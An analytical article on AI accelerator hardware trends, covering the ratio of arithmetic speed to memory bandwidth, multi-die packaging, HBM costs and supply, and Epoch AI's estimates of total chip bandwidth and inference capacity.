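In 16-bit arithmetic, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is no longer widening. Machine balance doubled every two years between the P100 and the H100, then fell 29% by 2026. In the fastest format, the gap is still widening, but more slowly, with the balance doubling every 1.5 years up to the H100 and every 2.5 years after it.

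Among chips with matrix units, growth in 16-bit arithmetic slowed only slightly, from about 2.2-fold every two years between the V100 and the H100 to 2.0-fold since. The slowdown looks larger over the full first period because that period includes the arrival of matrix units. Bandwidth growth changed more, rising from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold every two years and overtaking the growth rate of arithmetic.

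These rates depend on the first and last chip of each period. Machine balance in 16-bit arithmetic is almost the same on the H200 and Rubin and higher on the B200 and B300 between them, so it has not fallen steadily since 2022. It has stopped rising, but could equally be described as moving between about 200 and 300 FLOP per byte since the H100.

An 8-bit series can only start with the H100, and it yields a third result. Arithmetic speed grew 8.8-fold in four years, or 3.0-fold every two years. Machine balance rose from 591 to 911 FLOP per byte, a rate at which it would double every 6.4 years. FP8 speed has therefore grown as fast as the older estimate of threefold every two years, but bandwidth has grown much faster than that estimate's 1.6-fold.

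AMD's chips show the same pattern. From the MI300X to the MI455X, the balance fell from 247 to 215 in 16-bit arithmetic and rose from 493 to 863 in 8-bit. It rose 3.5-fold when measured in each chip's fastest format.

In the fastest format, the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth has widened partly because each number is smaller. The H100 can do 591 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit number. Rubin can do 911 in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit number, or about 1,025 including the scale factors of NVIDIA's FP4 format. Operations per number fetched therefore rose 1.5- to 1.7-fold in four years, compared with 3.1-fold for FLOP per byte. An operator needs more than 500 tokens in a batch to use Rubin's full FP4 speed.

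### Several dies in one chip

In all these growth rates, a package counts as one chip, but packages now often contain several dies. Wccftech describes Rubin as having two dies, each as large as manufacturing equipment can make, while the H100 has one. TechBriefly (2025) reports that Ironwood has two compute dies.

Counting each die separately changes the growth rates since 2022 a great deal:

| From the H100 to Rubin, multiple per two years | Per package | Per die |
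|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed, 16-bit | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Arithmetic speed, fastest format | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Memory bandwidth per die grew about as fast after 2022 as before. Almost all of the apparent acceleration came from adding a second die, with its own memory, to the package. Machine balance is the same whether calculated per die or per package.

NVIDIA has used both package and die counts. It first named the 72-package Rubin rack NVL144, for its 144 dies, and then went back to NVL72, as Glenn K. Lockwood notes in an overview of the chip. The rack's advertised FP4 speed was 3.6 million TFLOP/s under both names.

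Putting more chips in a package can make it faster with little change in the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that the TPU 8i Max puts two chips on one package, which would explain why it has exactly twice the arithmetic speed and bandwidth of the 8i. NVIDIA originally announced Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, with four dies and 100,000 TFLOP/s in FP4. That is twice Rubin's sparse rating from twice as many dies, so the speed per die is unchanged.

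AMD's latest chip, the MI455X, has eight compute dies, the same number as the MI355X, so its fourfold gain in FP8 came from faster dies. Memory bandwidth per compute die rose 2.9-fold because the MI455X has more memory stacks and a wider interface.

### The edge of the chip and the speed of DRAM

An HBM stack has to sit next to the die it serves, since its wires work best over very short distances. The length of the die's edge therefore limits how many stacks it can have. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a typical layout in which each processor die has two stacks along each of its long edges, so a package with two dies has eight.

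Arithmetic has no such limit, because multipliers can fill the whole area of the die. A square die twice as wide and twice as long would have room for four times as many multipliers but only twice as many stacks along its edges. Designers cannot make dies much larger anyway, since the largest are already close to the manufacturing limit. Adding dies gives them more edge, and wider stacks like those of HBM4 give them more connections per stack.

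Accelerator designers can also send data faster over each wire, but this depends on the memory makers. Tom's Hardware, citing the market researcher TrendForce, reported that NVIDIA wanted more than 11 Gbit/s per pin for Rubin and that all three suppliers had to rework their designs. Rubin's final bandwidth corresponds to 9.4 Gbit/s per pin, still 17% above the top speed of 8 Gbit/s in JEDEC's announcement. At 8 Gbit/s, Rubin's eight stacks would deliver 16.4 TB/s.

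### Energy per bit

Moving more bits per second takes more power unless the energy per bit falls in proportion. Siemens says HBM3E is 2.5 times as efficient per watt as HBM2E, and its bandwidth per stack is about 2.6 times as high, so a stack of either should draw about the same power at full speed.

Micron's HBM4 has 2.3 times the bandwidth of the company's HBM3E but only 20% better power efficiency, which implies that a stack at full speed draws almost twice as much power. This is only an estimate, since makers measure efficiency in different ways, but it suggests why running the pins faster gets harder with each generation. The extra heat has to be removed from a stack that sits beside a processor producing far more heat.

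HBM4 lets suppliers choose 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 or 0.9 volts for the data connections. The energy needed to switch a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 0.7 volts would save about 40% of the switching energy on those wires, but would not reduce the energy used inside the DRAM.

Chips can also save energy by avoiding reads from main memory. AMD gave the MI455X 192 MB of shared cache, six times as much as the MI355X, with a bandwidth of 54 TB/s. The chip can also send the result of one memory read to several processing units at once, so they do not each have to fetch the same weights. Google tripled the on-chip memory of the TPU 8i to 384 MB to hold more of a conversation's stored context.

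These measures make real programs faster without changing rated bandwidth, so machine balance somewhat understates the improvement. But the TPU 8i's main memory is still 750 times as large as its on-chip memory, so a large model's weights have to come from HBM.

### The cost of bandwidth

HBM has become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimated what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their AI chips by multiplying the cost of each chip's parts by the number of chips produced. HBM's share of this spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The share for logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at about 13–14%, and the share for advanced packaging fell from 19% to 15%.

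Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

The uncertainty is considerable but does not change the ranking. If only the cost of HBM varies within Epoch AI's 90% interval, its share rose from 48–56% to 60–67%. If HBM's cost is at one extreme and every other component's is at the opposite extreme, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap, but such a combination of errors is unlikely. The data stop before HBM4, and they include the cost of capacity as well as bandwidth, because buyers cannot buy one without the other.

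By the end of 2025, chip designers were spending almost five times as much on memory as on logic. Extra arithmetic is therefore cheap compared with memory, so designers have a reason to add it even if many programs cannot use it all.

GDDR7 memory is cheaper than HBM but delivers much less bandwidth. NVIDIA designed the Rubin CPX with 128 GB of it. SemiAnalysis estimates that GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM and gives the chip about 2 TB/s of bandwidth, compared with the 20.5 TB/s planned at the time for the main Rubin GPU.

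Those figures suggest that HBM costs more than GDDR7 per gigabyte but less per unit of bandwidth. If GDDR7 costs half as much per gigabyte as HBM4, the main Rubin's 288 GB of HBM4 costs 4.5 times as much as the CPX's memory but delivers ten times the bandwidth. GDDR7 would have to be about 78% cheaper per gigabyte than HBM4 to cost the same per unit of bandwidth. The calculation leaves out packaging, which adds to the cost of HBM.

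Prices have since risen sharply. The research firm Bernstein warned that HBM4 prices would triple to $53 per gigabyte, according to a headline on Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. At that price, the memory on one Rubin GPU would cost about $15,000, and the memory in a rack about $1.1 million.

Supply may also limit the next chip. NVIDIA first announced Rubin Ultra with 1 TB of memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, a memory shortage has led the company to test designs with as little as 192 GB, some of which go back to HBM4. If NVIDIA reached the lower capacity by using fewer stacks, the chip would also lose bandwidth.

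## Bandwidth and compute summed over all AI chips sold

The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown much faster than the bandwidth of any one chip, because companies buy more chips every year. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined HBM bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, equal to that of 21 million H100s, and that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI separately estimated that total compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The underlying sales figures do not support the conclusion that machine balance across all these chips fell by a fifth every year, although the ratio of the two growth rates suggests it.

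### More chips and different chips

Total bandwidth is the number of chips times their average bandwidth, and total arithmetic speed works the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined arithmetic speed doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% faster.

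The average depends on which chips sell, so it can stay flat while each maker's newest chip improves. The bandwidth figures in the table below are Epoch AI's estimates of units sold multiplied by each chip's rated bandwidth. They cover the A100, H100, H200, MI300X and four TPUs (v4, v5e, v5p and v6e). These chips provided 80–96% of the arithmetic speed Epoch AI counted in each period.

| Period | Chips sold (millions) | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | FLOP per byte, 8-bit |
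|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.82 | 1.66 | 2.0 | 326 |
| 2023 | 2.09 | 4.29 | 2.1 | 527 |
| January–September 2024 | 3.78 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 528 |

The total memory bandwidth of AI chips sold in 2023 was 2.6 times the 2022 total, but average bandwidth per chip rose only 2%. The H100 had 64% more bandwidth than the A100 it replaced, but the 2023 figures also include almost 800,000 TPU v5es with 0.8 TB/s each. Machine balance rose 62% in 2023 because the H100 improved on the A100 by a larger factor in arithmetic speed than in bandwidth.

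### How Epoch AI estimated total bandwidth

For each quarter, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips shipped by their rated bandwidth. The ratings come from makers' datasheets where possible, and from public reports for Huawei's and Amazon's chips. If a chip came in several versions, Epoch AI used the bandwidth of the best-selling one, or the geometric mean of all the versions' bandwidths when it could not tell which sold best.

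The main difficulty was that NVIDIA's accounts combine sales of the H100 and H200, which have different bandwidths. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share of these sales followed an S-shaped curve, and estimated it by simulation:

1. Draw the number of chips shipped in each quarter at random from a range around the best estimate.
2. Draw a curve at random, by choosing when the H200's share reached about half, how fast it rose from 20% to 80%, and where it levelled off.
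3. Compare the result with six pieces of public evidence, and give more weight to draws that fit them better.
4. Take the weighted median and a 90% interval.

Four of the six are estimates of the H200's share in successive quarters, rising from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025. The other two are the total number of H200s produced, about two million, and the total number of H100s and H200s sold outside China by October 2025, about four million.

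Counting all two million H200s as H100s would lower total bandwidth by only 2.9 million TB/s, or about 4%. The split between the two chips matters more in individual quarters. If H200s made up 55% of the H100s and H200s that NVIDIA sold in the last quarter of 2024, those chips had 24% more bandwidth than the same number of H100s.

Epoch AI also tested how much the choice of chip versions affects its estimates. The test gave 90% intervals of 68 to 75 million TB/s for total bandwidth and 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year for its growth. These intervals do not cover errors in the number of chips sold, which can be larger. For the number of H100s and H200s sold in the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 15% below its central estimate to 17% above. Errors in different quarters partly cancel out in the total, unless they share a cause.

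The total counts chips shipped, including some not yet installed and some that may be out of use. Most of its growth came from higher sales. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth per GPU grew 2.4-fold every two years, or 1.55-fold a year. Even if all chips had improved that fast, the number of chips would have had to grow 2.6-fold a year for total bandwidth to grow 4.1-fold a year.

Memory supply may now limit that growth. AI chips used over 90% of all HBM produced in 2025, so their makers can get little more of it by outbidding other buyers. Further growth has to come from higher HBM production or from more bandwidth per stack.

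### Whether total bandwidth outgrew total compute

The bandwidth and compute estimates are comparable only if they cover the same chips and period and the compute estimate uses a single number format.

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, and its conversion rates show that it uses 8-bit speeds. It counts a TPU v4 as 0.139 of an H100, which is the ratio of the TPU v4's peak of 275 TFLOP/s to the H100's 8-bit rating. The ratio to the H100's 16-bit rating is 0.278. A switch to 4-bit arithmetic therefore does not inflate the compute estimate.

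Both estimates also draw on Epoch AI's sales data for the same five companies. The data cover only NVIDIA's chips for the first three quarters of 2022, include Google's from the fourth quarter, and include AMD's, Amazon's and Huawei's only from 2024. Part of the growth in both totals therefore comes from wider coverage.

The starting date causes a bigger problem, because a running total that begins at zero grows very quickly at first, whatever happens to sales. NVIDIA's A100s provided about 0.3 million TB/s in the first quarter of 2022. If the total reached 70 million TB/s at the end of 2025, it grew 4.3-fold a year from the first quarter of 2022, but about 3.5-fold a year from the end of 2022. The published rate of 4.1 is closer to the first figure. A compute estimate that gave less weight to the early quarters, or included chips sold before 2022, would show slower growth than the bandwidth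 estimate even if bandwidth and compute had grown equally fast.

Something like this probably happened, because the two published rates do not fit the chips sold. They imply that machine balance fell from 326 FLOP per byte at the end of 2022 to about 170 three years later. But the 8-bit balance is 412 for the H200 and 563 for the B200, and the balance of the running total for the eight chips in the table rose to about 507 by September 2024. The table leaves out NVIDIA's H20, which has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The H20 probably lowers the true figure, but the roughly 640,000 sold in the first nine months of 2024 were too few to halve it.

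The 4.1-fold and 3.3-fold rates are therefore not evidence that the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth is closing. A proper comparison would use the ratio of total compute to total bandwidth in each quarter.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports a third rate, 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024, for the compute of the chips sold in each quarter rather than the running total of compute sold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the growth of the same measure in 2023 at roughly sixfold. When sales growth slows like this, the running total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because large new shipments are still being added to a small base.

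### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has called total HBM bandwidth a rough proxy for the world's capacity to run AI models. In November 2026 it introduced a more detailed measure, the Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how much inference (running a trained model) a chip can do for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the index as a way to compare chips that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

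Any such estimate has to assume a response speed for each user, because a system can produce more output in total by answering each user more slowly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from MLPerf tests of NVIDIA's 72-GPU Rubin system. With five requests at a time, the system produced 161 tokens a second for each request, or 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second in total but 32 for each request, and a tenth of the requests waited more than nine seconds for their first token.

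The index scores chips relative to the GB300, the version of the B300 in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 can do roughly 25 times as much agent work as an H100, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth doesn't explain the difference either, since the B300 has only about 2.4 times as much as the H100.

### What could explain a factor of 25

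Part of the gain comes from linking more GPUs together. The index rates a GB300 at about 1.9 times a B300 in an eight-GPU server. Both use the same silicon, but GB300s are linked in groups of 72 instead of eight.

Epoch AI's published figures do not divide the rest, but the chips' ratings allow a rough estimate. NVIDIA's 4-bit format cuts memory traffic about 1.8-fold compared with 8-bit numbers. If the index lets the GB300 use this format while the H100 uses 8-bit numbers, the factors are:

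| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | up to 1.8 |
| Groups of 72 GPUs instead of eight | 1.9 |
| Remainder, including memory capacity | at least 3.1 |

If the index excludes gains from 4-bit numbers, the remainder rises to 5.5. The result hardly changes for programs limited by arithmetic, which would gain 2.5-fold from faster 8-bit circuits instead of 2.4-fold from bandwidth. The division into factors is only approximate because the factors affect one another. For instance, smaller numbers also leave more memory free.

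Adding memory can increase the space for users' conversations more than proportionally, because the model's weights take up a fixed amount. GLM 5.3, an open-weight language model, has 744 billion parameters, which take up about 420 GB in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves about 220 GB for the KV cache, the stored context of users' conversations. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 with 180 GB, so eight of them have 1,440 GB, which leaves about 1,020 GB. The B200s have 2.25 times the memory but 4.6 times as much room for the KV cache, so the operator can run larger batches.

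Agents need a lot of cache space. SemiAnalysis's AgentX benchmark replays real sessions with coding agents. The context grows with every turn, and the system reads most of each request from the cache instead of recomputing it. Results therefore depend on cache capacity and on how fast cached data can move between servers, as well as on chip speed.

WEKA, a storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius tested the effect of more cache space by running 512 simultaneous coding sessions on a server with eight B300s, according to Nexithon Technologies. When the cache had to fit in HBM, 60% of the server's prompt processing went to recomputing context it had already read. Adding a shared store of flash memory raised output per GPU 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that received their first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. HBM bandwidth and peak arithmetic speed stayed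 the same, so more memory capacity could plausibly raise output threefold or more for this kind of work. However, WEKA has an interest in the result, and flash is much slower than HBM.

Large groups of linked GPUs also save memory, because they can share one copy of the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 900 GB in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. One copy would fill 80% of the memory of eight H200s. Spread over 72 GPUs, it would take up 12.5 GB on each. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,575 GB and not fit on eight H200s.

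This may be why the GB300's advantage varies so much between models. On AgentX, NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an eight-GPU H200 system with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. On AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H100's generation, according to NVIDIA. These results make a factor of 25 believable, but they are maximums, and they are measured per megawatt rather than per chip. If one GPU draws twice as much power as another, a 20-fold advantage per megawatt is a 40-fold advantage per chip.

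### Total capacity for agent work

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data. Total capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of compute therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

A change in the mix of chips could produce this rise without any chip improving during the year. By the index, a GB300 does ten times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit compute as an H100. If these were the only two chips, raising the GB300's share of total compute from 20% to 44% would increase capacity per unit of compute 1.8-fold. Once the newer systems make up most of the total, growth from the changing mix stops until another generation brings a similar improvement.

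The increase also depends on the workload. The index models agents with long contexts, which benefit greatly from memory capacity and fast links. A program that multiplies large matrices on a single chip would speed up only about as much as the chip's arithmetic did.

### Chips without HBM

Epoch AI's bandwidth total leaves out smaller makers such as Groq and Cerebras, whose chips keep their working data in on-chip SRAM. Figures for Groq's SRAM bandwidth range from about 80 to 150 TB/s, or 10 to 19 times the B200's memory bandwidth. At the higher figure, half a million Groq chips would have more bandwidth than all the HBM in Epoch AI's total.

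But adding SRAM bandwidth to the total would greatly overstate the world's capacity to run large models, because each chip holds so little data. Storing GLM 5.3's 4-bit weights would take more than 800 chips with 500 MB each, before allowing any space for users' conversations. Such a chip could read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds at 150 TB/s, whereas an H100 needs 24 milliseconds. SRAM suits operators who want very fast answers and can spread a model over many chips. NVIDIA has licensed Groq's technology, so a total that counts only HBM may miss more of the industry's capacity in the future.
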